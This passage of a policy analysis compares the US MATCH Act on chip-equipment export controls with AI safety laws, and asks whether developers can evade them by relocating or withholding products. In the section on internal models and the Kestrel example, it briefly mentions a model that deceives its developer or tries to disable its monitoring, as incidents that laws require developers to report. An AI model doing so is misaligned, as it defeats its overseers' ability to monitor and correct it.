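If the president signed the bill on 1 January 2027, the lists would be due on 2 March, the allies' deadline would fall on 31 May, and an extension could move it to 29 August. Allies would have only 90 days to write rules after seeing the final lists. After the January 2023 deal, Japan took about 175 days to bring its controls into force and the Netherlands about 215, even though both had already agreed to act. Rules on servicing would probably take longest, because neither country has a law that clearly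 covers it.

### Any American content at all

The bill applies to "applicable items", meaning anything that American export law covers or could be made to cover. One part of the definition sets the de minimis threshold at zero, instead of the usual 25 percent for China. A €50 million Dutch machine would qualify if it contained a single controlled American sensor worth €500.

Replacing its American parts would be nearly useless to a toolmaker, because the definition also covers any foreign product containing a chip "presumptively" designed or made with American technology, software or equipment. That includes almost any modern machine, and the seller would presumably have to prove otherwise.

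BIS applied much the same tests to chipmaking equipment in December 2024, but exempted 33 countries. Under the MATCH Act, an ally that missed the deadline would in effect lose that exemption. The Senate text goes slightly further than the House bill because it counts any American content, not only controlled content.

### The Senate text and the scaled-back House version

The US Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) puts more weight on persuasion. It describes a diplomatic agreement, supported by unspecified "positive incentives", as the best way to align controls. Before extending American controls to any ally, officials must certify for that ally that diplomacy has failed and that more delay would materially undermine US national security.

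The two April bills share most of their deadlines and targets, but the Senate bill has no end date. Because of that difference, the description of the controls as almost immutable in the newsletter ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* fits the Senate bill better than the House one, although the article calls the two bills identical in substance.

The House version soon became milder. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026) reported on 16 April that the original bill had alarmed companies in America and abroad and one expert had called it a "runaway train". Baumgartner then offered a replacement, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

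| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House substitute, 20 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of tools and fabs | 60 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Single extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Sales to listed fabs | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at listed fabs | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Licence needed, no denial policy |
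| Tools listed automatically | Immersion DUV, cryogenic etching, HBM-related tools, cobalt deposition, tools that already need a licence for China | Much the same | Immersion DUV and tools under the main existing controls |
| Companies covered | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong, Chinese toolmakers, and their affiliates and partners | Much the same | Already restricted sites of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC; Chinese toolmakers |
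| End date | After five years | None | After five years |

The substitute also covers other Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, so Huawei's most important plants would probably still count.

The substitute is better designed in two ways. The April bills test whether China can make a comparable tool as of the day the act becomes law. If a Chinese company caught up in etching two years later, allied firms would still be barred from selling China tools it could make itself. The substitute drops that fixed date, so the yearly review could take the tool off the list. It also lets Washington restore controls if an ally weakens its "licensing administration policies or practices". This addresses a gap that has persisted since 2023, when allies adopted similar lists but decided license applications differently.

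The longer deadline would give Chinese fabs more time to stock up. At the 2024 rate of 90 a year, China would buy about 37 immersion machines in 150 days and 59 in 240. Dutch officials could prevent a rush by refusing licences in the meantime, but a government that opposes the act may not want to.

### The case for a deadline

Supporters argue first that the present rules are unfair to American companies, which gave up business that Dutch and Japanese ones kept. American toolmakers agree that competition is still uneven, according to Reuters, but they didn't welcome the April bill, which added restrictions on their own sales. Those included countrywide curbs on cryogenic etching tools, which both Lam and Tokyo Electron make. The substitute removed those curbs. It also states that nothing in the act directs officials to adopt unilateral controls that go further in practice than the allies'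 own, which seems meant to reassure American companies.

American law already covers many cases in which allies buy American tools and resell them to China, although some supporters of the act claim otherwise. According to the Vandenberg Coalition's *PRIMER* (2026), a briefing from an American foreign policy group, US controls do not stop such resales. The larger gap concerns machines that allied companies make themselves and the engineers who maintain them.

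The act could have the most effect by restricting servicing. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese fabs to calibrate machines and replace parts, and that some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without them. It also reports that servicing in China brings in as much as 25 percent of an allied company's income, which can't be right for ASML, because its entire business in China is about 20 percent of its sales. The substitute lets officials approve servicing case by case, so the act's main benefit depends on which text Congress adopts.

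Supporters' third argument is that negotiation has taken too long. American officials had been pressing allies over servicing since at least March 2024, with little result. BIS did not substantially update its equipment controls after December 2024, while the Trump administration loosened some curbs on chips. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* presents the bill as an attempt to write the controls into law so that the Commerce Department could not change them at will. The change would also make it harder for a president to trade the controls away in talks with Beijing.

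Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without these machines "China can't make their own chips". This is too strong as a general claim, since China makes many older chips and already has hundreds of foreign machines. It is more plausible for new capacity in advanced chips.

### Sovereignty

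The Dutch government's main objection is that The Hague, not Washington, should decide what Dutch companies export. *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (NL Times, 2026) reported in June that trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma seemed mainly irritated after meeting his American counterpart. In November the cabinet formally rejected the bill, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the cabinet told Politico the act's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners.

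The European Commission takes the same view. Trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said in early December that allies should agree on export controls through consultation, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). EU trade ministers also complained publicly. Japan's government appears to have stayed out of the public argument, although the act would affect Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon.

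ASML, whose chief executive opposes further restrictions, could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). JPMorgan, cited by 葉, estimates that the proposed controls would cut ASML's expected 2028 revenue by 10 percent. China's current share of ASML's sales is about twice that, but the loss may be smaller because ordinary Chinese fabs could still buy dry lithography machines.

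ChinaTalk replies that Washington has been negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese for years, whereas President Reagan gave little warning before he extended his pipeline sanctions to European companies in 1982. It adds that Europe saw the pipeline as vital to its energy security, while the MATCH Act threatens the sales of a few companies. It also says the allies have larger grievances, including American threats to annex Greenland. Finally, it argues that the Netherlands and Japan implicitly accept American jurisdiction, because they let Washington use the Foreign Direct Product Rule to stop banned tools from moving through other countries.

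The last reply is weak because the Dutch and Japanese accepted a rule that exempted them, and the bill would end the exemption if they refused to align. The case does differ from 1982, but that doesn't settle whether Washington could enforce its claim. The ultimate penalty would be cutting ASML off from American technology. That could also stop production of the EUV machines that TSMC, Samsung and American chipmakers need, so the threat may be hard to carry out.

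### Chinese retaliation

China has objected at each stage. In April Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for its embassy in Washington, accused the United States of coercing other countries into a "technological blockade", according to Reuters. In July, as senators prepared to add the bill to defence legislation, Beijing called American chip curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China could restrict exports of simple chips, as it did in the Nexperia dispute, or of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many electronic parts.

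ChinaTalk thinks Congress could soften China's reaction by acting in the president's place. American negotiators could then tell Beijing that they have no power to change the law, which would keep equipment controls out of any bargain. ChinaTalk cites the Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974, in which Congress denied normal trade terms to the Soviet Union, and says the Soviet reaction was minimal. But Moscow cancelled its trade agreement with Washington over the amendment in January 1975. ChinaTalk concedes that China may not care which branch of the American government was responsible.

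This argument is of little help to allies, whose own ministers would have to sign the matching controls. A government that feared Beijing might prefer to miss the deadline and tell China that American law had stopped the sales. It would give up control over the licences but could avoid some of the blame. If several allies made that choice, the act would restrict their exports without producing the alignment in its title.

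The danger of Chinese retaliation is a good reason for allies to act together and build up stocks before tightening controls. It's a weaker reason for never tightening them, because a government that always yields to such threats gives China a say in its export policy. A fixed deadline of 150 days leaves little time to coordinate or build up stocks.

### Would Chinese fabs keep running?

Servicing might continue even if allied companies withdrew completely, because many of the engineers are Chinese. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire field engineers locally and that the industry often uses subcontractors. If the companies left, fabs could hire the same people at higher pay. The engineers would lose their employers' support, since the bill's definition of servicing covers training, remote diagnosis and software updates, but American officials could do little to stop them from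 repairing machines in China.

Parts could be harder to replace than people. A DUV machine occasionally needs a new laser source, and the authorised suppliers include Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. Under the House text, if Japan missed the deadline, the American ban would cover all applicable items going from Japan to a listed fab, and a laser containing ordinary control chips would almost certainly qualify. The text is clearer than ChinaTalk suggests when it calls the bill too vague to show whether these suppliers could keep delivering. Enforcement is less certain, and ChinaTalk expects the administration to do the minimum. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might also supply a substitute.

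The act would probably also give Chinese toolmakers more customers. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition tools are already at or near the level needed for advanced chips, though they may be slower and too few. It sees no ready replacement for ASML's lithography machines, and thinks losing them could end advanced chipmaking in China for some years. To counter Chinese toolmakers, the bill would treat their own sites as listed facilities, cutting off foreign components just as demand for their machines rises. That would close much of the gap the 2023 controls left for components, but it would work less well for etching tools, where Chinese companies need less foreign help.

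Memory is a more immediate problem during the current shortage, as Benson and Linafelter warned. The exemption for foreign-owned fabs would keep Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese plants supplied. Under the substitute, officials could also license servicing at CXMT and YMTC until supply improved. The stricter April texts do not allow such licenses, and if CXMT's output fell, its customers would start bidding for Korean chips.

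BIS may also have too few people for the job. It would have to review the world's chip equipment every year, compare several countries' licensing decisions and handle applications from foreign companies that have never needed its permission. It would take on this work only a couple of years after cutting back its contacts with allied governments. A policy of denial would reduce the work because refusing every application takes little judgement. Allies that aligned would also reduce it by processing their own licences. The substitute's case-by-case approach to servicing is more lenient towards allies but would need more American officials who understand the machines.

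### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the substitute by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. In June Baumgartner proposed adding the measure to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The proposed text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), kept the 240-day deadline. It also required officials to consult allies when drawing up the lists and allowed certifications to stay confidential. An ally that refused Chinese licences could therefore get credit in Washington without announcing the policy to Beijing.

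In the Senate, the MATCH Act and two other bills on AI chips went into a package of late additions to the defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July news item that Senator Banks' office republished. American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the Act, described the Senate version as stronger than the one the House committee had approved. The two chambers therefore had to settle their differences over deadlines and servicing, as well as whether to include the measure at all.

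On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed. A European official told reporters that the White House had described the MATCH Act as Congress's own initiative, so allied governments had to lobby Congress directly. Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten announced an appeal to Congress, and Sjoerdsma arranged an urgent trip to Washington for the following week (The Hague Insider, *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions*, 2026).

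By 8 December the outcome was in doubt again. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the proposal was too broad and might be left out of the defence bill if Congress could not amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). He still expected enough political support for further limits on China's access to chip technology. Sjoerdsma had talks scheduled for 9 and 10 December. If the measure is left out of the defence bill and Congress doesn't pass it separately, it will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

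## AI safety rules: can developers move or withhold to avoid them?

Supporters of the MATCH Act want allies to stop their companies from selling to a rival. AI safety rules instead put duties on a government's own developers and on foreign developers that sell to its citizens. These rules also differ between allies, so a developer could try to avoid the strict ones. It could move its training or staff abroad, withhold its product from countries that have them, or lobby against a rule by threatening to do either. Developers have withheld products and made threats, but relocation seems to be rare.

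### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act carries the largest fines. It covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2 August 2025, providers have had to document how they trained these models. A stricter tier applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used 10^25 computing operations, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) lists the main duties for this tier as evaluating models, adversarial testing (trying to make a model misbehave) and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

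The EU has delayed other parts of the Act. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the first formal amendments to 27 July. They postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's regulator, AKOS). Systems built into regulated products such as medical devices have until August 2028. The duties on general-purpose models stayed on schedule, according to the National Law Review.

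A developer can't choose a lenient member state as easily as an exporter of dual-use goods can, because the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains that the office is now also the sole supervisor of applications whose provider made the underlying model.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers models trained with at least 10^26 operations that also meet other criteria in a government decree. Their developers must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, run a system for handling safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The ministry said it would impose no fines for at least the first year. Under Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, companies should cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate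 harmful cases and give advice but cannot impose fines.

The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release under agreements with the main developers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). An order of 2 June gives officials access to some models up to 30 days before release if the developer agrees (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). The White House finished the framework for these reviews in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a pledge on internal controls and independent audits. Duball describes the approach as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally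 binding' safety commitments*.

American states have gone further. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the state's law in a database of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of these models must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk if their annual revenue is over $500 million. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

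New York and Illinois copied these thresholds. New York had planned to count training costs above $100 million as well, but dropped that test to match California, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Connecticut used the same thresholds for its whistleblower protections, which took effect in October 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini.

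| | Status in December 2026 | Models covered | Testing | Incident reports | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | In force | General-purpose; stricter duties above 10^25 operations | Evaluation and adversarial testing | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| South Korea | In force, fines on hold | From 10^26, with other criteria | Risk assessment | Results go to the ministry | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
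| Japan | In force | No threshold | None required | None required | None |
| US federal | Voluntary | "Covered frontier models" | Voluntary review | None required | None |
| California | In force | Above 10^26 | Under the developer's own plan | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York | From January 2027 | Above 10^26 | Under the developer's own plan | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
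| Illinois | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Above 10^26 | Own plan, plus a yearly independent audit | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

The Illinois figures come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois's audit requirement is the largest difference between the state laws, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a significant step beyond California and New York.

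The fines differ far more than the duties. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could owe the EU $600 million, but South Korea only about $20,000. The Korean fine alone would hardly persuade a developer to run an expensive test, but officials may still get cooperation because few companies want a public quarrel with a government whose citizens are their customers.

Congress may replace the state laws. The original version of the House's FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In November one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, released a summary of a new version that would leave stricter state laws in place. A Senate draft would override state laws but impose a federal duty of care and let the federal government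 stop a model's release, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

### Relocation

No large developer has announced that it moved its headquarters or a training run to escape an AI safety law. OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed in San Francisco since California's law took effect in January 2026. A company that moved to escape a law might give another reason, so the lack of announcements is only weak evidence that none has done so.

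Developers would gain little by moving to avoid safety rules. They already train models far from their offices, because data centres need land and electricity. OpenAI uses a large site in Abilene, Texas, and xAI built its main one in Memphis, Tennessee. California's law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a frontier model, wherever the computers were, so training in Texas doesn't exempt OpenAI.

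The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. To avoid it, a developer would have to close its New York offices and stop serving customers there. California's law has no such clause, but a court would probably still require some connection between the developer and the state before enforcing a penalty.

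Moving staff is also expensive. Experienced researchers are concentrated in a few cities and can easily find another employer if they don't want to leave. Moving could become worthwhile if a country adopted much heavier duties, such as a licence for every training run. The laws now in force mostly require paperwork and tests that the leading developers already do.

### Withheld products

Developers have kept products out of strict markets several times, mostly in Europe:

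| Company and product | What happened | The company's reason or the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Blocked users in Italy from 31 March to 28 April 2023 | An order from Italy's privacy regulator |
| Google, Bard | Opened in most countries in May 2023, but in the EU only on 13 July | Questions from Ireland's privacy regulator |
| Apple, Apple Intelligence | Announced in June 2024 that it would hold back the features; they reached iPhones in the EU in April 2025 | The EU's competition rules for large platforms, which Apple said could weaken privacy and security |
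| Meta, Llama models that process images | Announced in July 2024 that it would not release them in the EU | "The unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" |

Three of these disputes concerned personal data, including Meta's, which arose from doubts over whether it could train on Europeans' posts. Apple's concerned competition. The disputes show that companies will hold back a product when a rule is unclear or a regulator objects. None involved an AI safety law, so they do not show how companies would respond to a duty to test for catastrophic risk.

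Most of the delays were short. OpenAI returned to Italy after adding privacy notices and an age check, and Google changed Bard before launching it in the EU. Both companies wanted the customers, and the regulators got much of what they had asked for. Meta held out longer. Its licence for the image-reading models it released in September 2024 excluded companies and individuals based in the EU, although Europeans could still use other firms' products that contained the models. The licence for its next generation of models, released in April 2025, had the same exclusion.

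Meta also declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, so Meta could refuse it and still sell its services in Europe, at the risk of closer questioning by the AI Office. This option appeals to large companies with many lawyers, and it avoids the cost of leaving the European market.

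Withholding a product is lawful, and it doesn't defeat a rule that protects local users. If Europeans can't use a model, it can't give them dangerous medical advice. They also lose its benefits, which may outweigh the risks they avoid. But withholding a model doesn't prevent harm that crosses borders. A criminal in another country could still use it to attack a European hospital's computers.

### Lobbying and threats to leave

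Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in London in May 2023 that the company would try to comply with the AI Act, but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The EU kept duties for general-purpose models in the final law, so the threat seems to have achieved little by itself.

OpenAI gave a related warning in August 2024 about SB 1047, a stricter California bill that came before SB 53. In a letter to the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, it predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. Wiener replied that this made no sense, because the bill would also cover companies based elsewhere that did business in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of how people used them, though he also stressed how many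 leading AI companies were based in California.

Newsom signed SB 53 a year later. It dropped several of the earlier bill's stricter duties, including the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* concludes that the most ambitious state proposals have failed, while modest ones that resemble industry practice have become law. This suggests that companies influenced the content of the rules more than their number. Threats to leave were only one source of that influence, alongside expert advice, campaign money and the argument that a strict bill would damage useful research.

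Companies can also argue that rules help a foreign rival, without threatening to relocate. President Trump was due to sign a broader version of his June 2026 order on 21 May, but pulled back because he thought it would harm American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that Trump had received calls from technology executives and David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Neither account mentions a threat to relocate.

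Other developers challenge the rules in court. xAI sued over Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department joined the case, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). A developer that wins such a case doesn't need to move or withhold anything to avoid the law. Lobbying against AI laws doesn't always work. In May 2026 the technology trade group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto the state's AI bill, warning of fragmented regulation, but he signed it.

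### Why rules on market access are hard to escape

The AI Act applies to companies anywhere that place AI on the EU market or whose AI outputs people use there, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. A developer that moves its computers out of the EU is therefore still covered if it serves customers there.

Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, a fifth of it in the EU, and keeps 30 percent of its revenue as profit. Leaving the EU would cost it $1.2 billion a year in profit. If compliance costs $50 million a year, it will stay. Suppose a different country's rules also cost $50 million a year to follow, but apply only to models trained on its territory. If moving the training costs $200 million once, the move pays for itself in four years.

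Whether a developer leaves or avoids a market depends heavily on the market's size. If a country provides only 1 percent of the developer's revenue, leaving it costs $60 million a year, barely more than complying. Companies may skip small countries that write strict rules alone, or launch there late. South Korea and Japan are large enough to matter to most developers, but neither has the EU's bargaining power.

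Even a government with a big market needs credible penalties to make developers comply. In the example, the largest EU fine would be $600 million, half of what the developer would lose by leaving, so a company could stay, ignore the rule and risk the fine. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, which is a more serious threat because the company would then lose the market anyway.

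Market rules are weakest against open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights for anyone to download. Meta could exclude European companies in its licence, but it couldn't stop copies of the model from reaching Europe. A regulator might pursue a European business that built a product on such a copy, but it would be much less likely to find a person running one at home.

### Models that never go on sale

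A developer can use a model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. Staff may use it to write software, run experiments or help design its successor. Mehta points out that these internal models are often the most capable, and describes internal use as among the least governed uses of AI.

A rule about sales may not apply to a model that its developer uses only internally, because nobody has placed it on a market. A rule about where a developer trains a model may not cover it either, if staff log in from another country. The AI Act's preamble excludes a developer's own model when it serves purely internal purposes, isn't essential to a product or service for others, and doesn't affect people's rights. Mehta notes that the Act imposes some duties during development, but these bind developers that intend to sell.

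Mehta's description fits California less well. SB 53 requires a large developer's plan to cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's own oversight. The developer must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of its internal risk assessments, normally every three months. It must report certain incidents within 15 days, such as a model deceiving its developer to undermine monitoring in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. New York will require much the same from January 2027, but with 72 hours to report incidents.

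Kestrel, a hypothetical company with $2 billion in revenue, trains a model in Japan with 3 × 10^26 operations. For a year, 500 researchers in Amsterdam use the model to write code and plan experiments. Kestrel then sells access to it in South Korea.

Japanese law requires no test or report during training. In Amsterdam, the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models probably don't apply, because Kestrel isn't selling the model in the EU. If Kestrel used the model to screen job applicants there, the rules on high-risk systems could apply from December 2027. South Korea's duties start to matter when Kestrel offers the model to Korean users. If the model had tried to disable its monitoring in Amsterdam eight months earlier, the three governments might not have learned of it at the time.

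Moving the training from Japan to Texas would change none of this, but moving the researchers would. If they moved to San Francisco, Kestrel would have to send California regular summaries, and report the attempt to disable monitoring if it met the law's definition of a critical incident. If they moved to New York, from 2027 Kestrel would also have to file a disclosure statement with the state before operating the model there, and pay a share of the regulator's costs.

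Selling in the EU instead of South Korea would subject Kestrel to the heavier testing duties, which it could avoid by cancelling the launch. It could also keep the large model in Amsterdam and sell Europeans a smaller one trained on the large model's answers. California counts the computing used to train a model and to modify it later. A small model trained from scratch on another's output might stay below 10^26 operations, although the large model would still count if Kestrel used it in California.

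Kestrel has only a modest incentive to do this, because reporting costs much less than relocating 500 people. The incentive would grow if regulators could stop internal use after reading a report, but none of the state laws gives officials a general power to do so.

### Duties on cloud providers

Most developers rent at least some of their computing power, so a government could place duties on the companies that own the chips. A data centre operator can hardly miss a large training job. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy 10,000 of Nvidia's B200 processors for about 86 days if they ran at 30 percent of their rated speed.

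Few governments have used this opportunity for safety. California's SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers with enough capacity to train a covered model, and to be able to cut them off, but the governor vetoed the bill. In January 2024 BIS proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report some large training runs, but it had not finished the rule when President Biden left office. SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws put duties on developers. BIS's November 2026 rule on data centres targets Chinese customers, so it wouldn't cover an American or Dutch developer training a dangerous model.

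A duty on cloud providers to report large training runs would help with Kestrel, since a Japanese data centre operator could report the run long before any sale. But the duty would again be tied to location, so if Japan alone adopted it, Kestrel could rent in Malaysia, much as Tencent rented in Japan. Kestrel could also train the model with one provider and refine it with another, so that neither handled enough computing to have to file a report. Customers would have to trust providers with more information about their work, and some would choose a provider that asked fewer questions.

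### Do stricter rules help rivals?

In March 2025 comments to the White House on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI warned that China could benefit from "regulatory arbitrage" if individual American states passed their own AI laws. OpenAI used the term loosely, since a Chinese developer wouldn't have to move anything or use another country's law. Its concern was that state laws would slow American companies but not Chinese ones. Chinese developers also face binding rules, including security reviews before they release many public AI services, though these focus heavily on political content.

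Abiri (2025), a law professor in China, disputes this argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, concluding that giving up safety rules would not make a country more secure. According to Abiri, the case for deregulation depends on gaining a lasting technological lead. But the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months, so any lead gained by abandoning safety rules would soon disappear. Abiri also argues that clear rules can encourage investment by reducing uncertainty, and that weaker oversight gives hostile groups easier access to tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

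The evidence on short-lived leads is useful but not conclusive. If a lead lasts six months, a rule that delays a developer by two months uses up a third of it. How much that matters depends on what a country could do with a six-month lead, such as finding and fixing weaknesses in its own computer networks. The claim about investment is weaker. As Abiri acknowledges in the notes, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and a car factory's emissions are easier to measure than a model's ability to deceive.

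Fast copying also weakens the case for any country acting alone. If a dangerous capability reaches foreign developers within a year, a strict national rule only delays the danger. Abiri's title describes countries cutting their safeguards for fear of one another and all ending up less safe. The argument is strongest if governments can jointly stop these cuts.

#### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, gives a more hopeful account of how strict rules spread. Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for cases in which companies follow EU rules worldwide because Europe's market is too valuable to leave and making separate versions of a product costs too much. The effect is strongest for rules that protect consumers, who don't move, and weak for rules on capital, which can.

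The Brussels effect applies only partly to AI. A developer usually trains one large model and sells it in many countries, so the tests it runs for the EU also apply to the product it sells in Brazil. Releases are much easier to divide by market, and Meta and Apple have left Europe out of some of theirs. The Brussels effect is therefore more likely to spread testing and documentation than limits on what a model may do or when it may go on sale.

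Governments can also copy EU rules into their own laws. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would let developers with a similar safety plan meet one of its requirements by agreeing to follow the EU's code of practice. The Illinois law that passed instead follows California's text closely. California's threshold is ten times higher than the EU's. California's law lets officials accept equivalent federal rules on incident reports in place of the state's own, but has no similar provision for European rules.

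CSIS finds that four measures, including a written safety framework, recur in American and foreign rules for frontier developers, and it sees a global baseline emerging. The EU may have helped create that baseline. But California's legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already published such frameworks voluntarily. It's hard to tell whether the EU influenced the companies or whether the EU and California both wrote the companies' existing practices into their rules.

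#### The case for competing rules

Some economists and lawyers think governments should try different rules and let companies and voters compare them. Early rules for a new technology are likely to contain mistakes, and a single worldwide rule would spread those mistakes everywhere. A developer's ability to leave also gives lawmakers a reason to avoid imposing pointless costs. According to Cooley, the EU delayed its high-risk rules partly because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. Countries that had waited could avoid the same error. Similarly, the United States' long delay over intrusion software led Wassenaar's members to improve their text.

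Competition works best when governments can see the results. If one state requires audits and another doesn't, they could compare within a few years how many errors the auditors find. They can't compare rare catastrophes this way. If a rule cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 percent to half a percent, governments could watch for decades without seeing a difference. They would have to judge the rule by less direct evidence, such as near misses or the quality of developers' tests.

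American companies make the opposite argument at home, where they want one national rule. CCIA estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions, and about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but these cover far more than frontier models, and states enacted only 131 of them. The state rules for the largest developers are quite similar, and Latham & Watkins expects existing compliance programmes to need only modest changes for Illinois, apart from the audit.

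### Where the comparison with chip controls fails

Chip controls deny a product to a rival, while AI safety rules aim to protect the public by restraining a country's own firms and foreign firms that want its customers. Backfilling, the main weakness of chip controls, therefore does little to weaken a rule on market access. If a developer leaves the EU and a competitor takes over its customers, the competitor has to follow the AI Act.

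Partial agreement also achieves more for AI safety rules than for controls on chipmaking equipment. Suppose five developers each have a 1 percent chance a year of causing a worldwide accident, and strict rules would halve it. With no rules, the chance of at least one accident in a year is about 4.9 percent. If all five follow the rules, it falls to 2.5 percent, and if only three do, it is about 3.5 percent. Covering three of the five developers therefore gives roughly three-fifths of the benefit. Controls on three of five equipment suppliers may achieve almost nothing if the other two can meet China's whole demand.

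The example assumes that the two uncovered developers don't grow at the expense of the others. If customers, researchers and money moved to them, the benefit would shrink. Such a shift is the strongest form that arbitrage over safety rules could take, but it would happen only if the strict rules cost enough to change where people work and what they buy. The laws in force in 2026 probably don't cost that much.

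The two kinds of rule also give companies different incentives to comply. A toolmaker that obeys a chip control loses Chinese orders it could otherwise fill, whereas a developer that obeys the AI Act keeps its European sales. Chinese buyers also have a strong incentive to search for gaps between allies' chip controls, but a developer looks for gaps in safety rules only when compliance costs more than the search.

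Washington has used an export control to address AI safety concerns at least once. Its June 2026 order on Anthropic's models was a response to reportedly weak safeguards. A safety rule would normally require the developer to fix specific problems and would apply to Americans as well.

China's role in AI safety rules also differs from its role in chip export controls. Allies can deny it lithography machines without its consent, as long as the few countries that make them agree. But Chinese developers are among the closest competitors to American ones, and a worldwide accident could start in China as easily as in the United States. Safety rules that apply only in allied countries would not reduce the risk from Chinese developers unless those developers wanted to sell there.

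## Coordination designs compared

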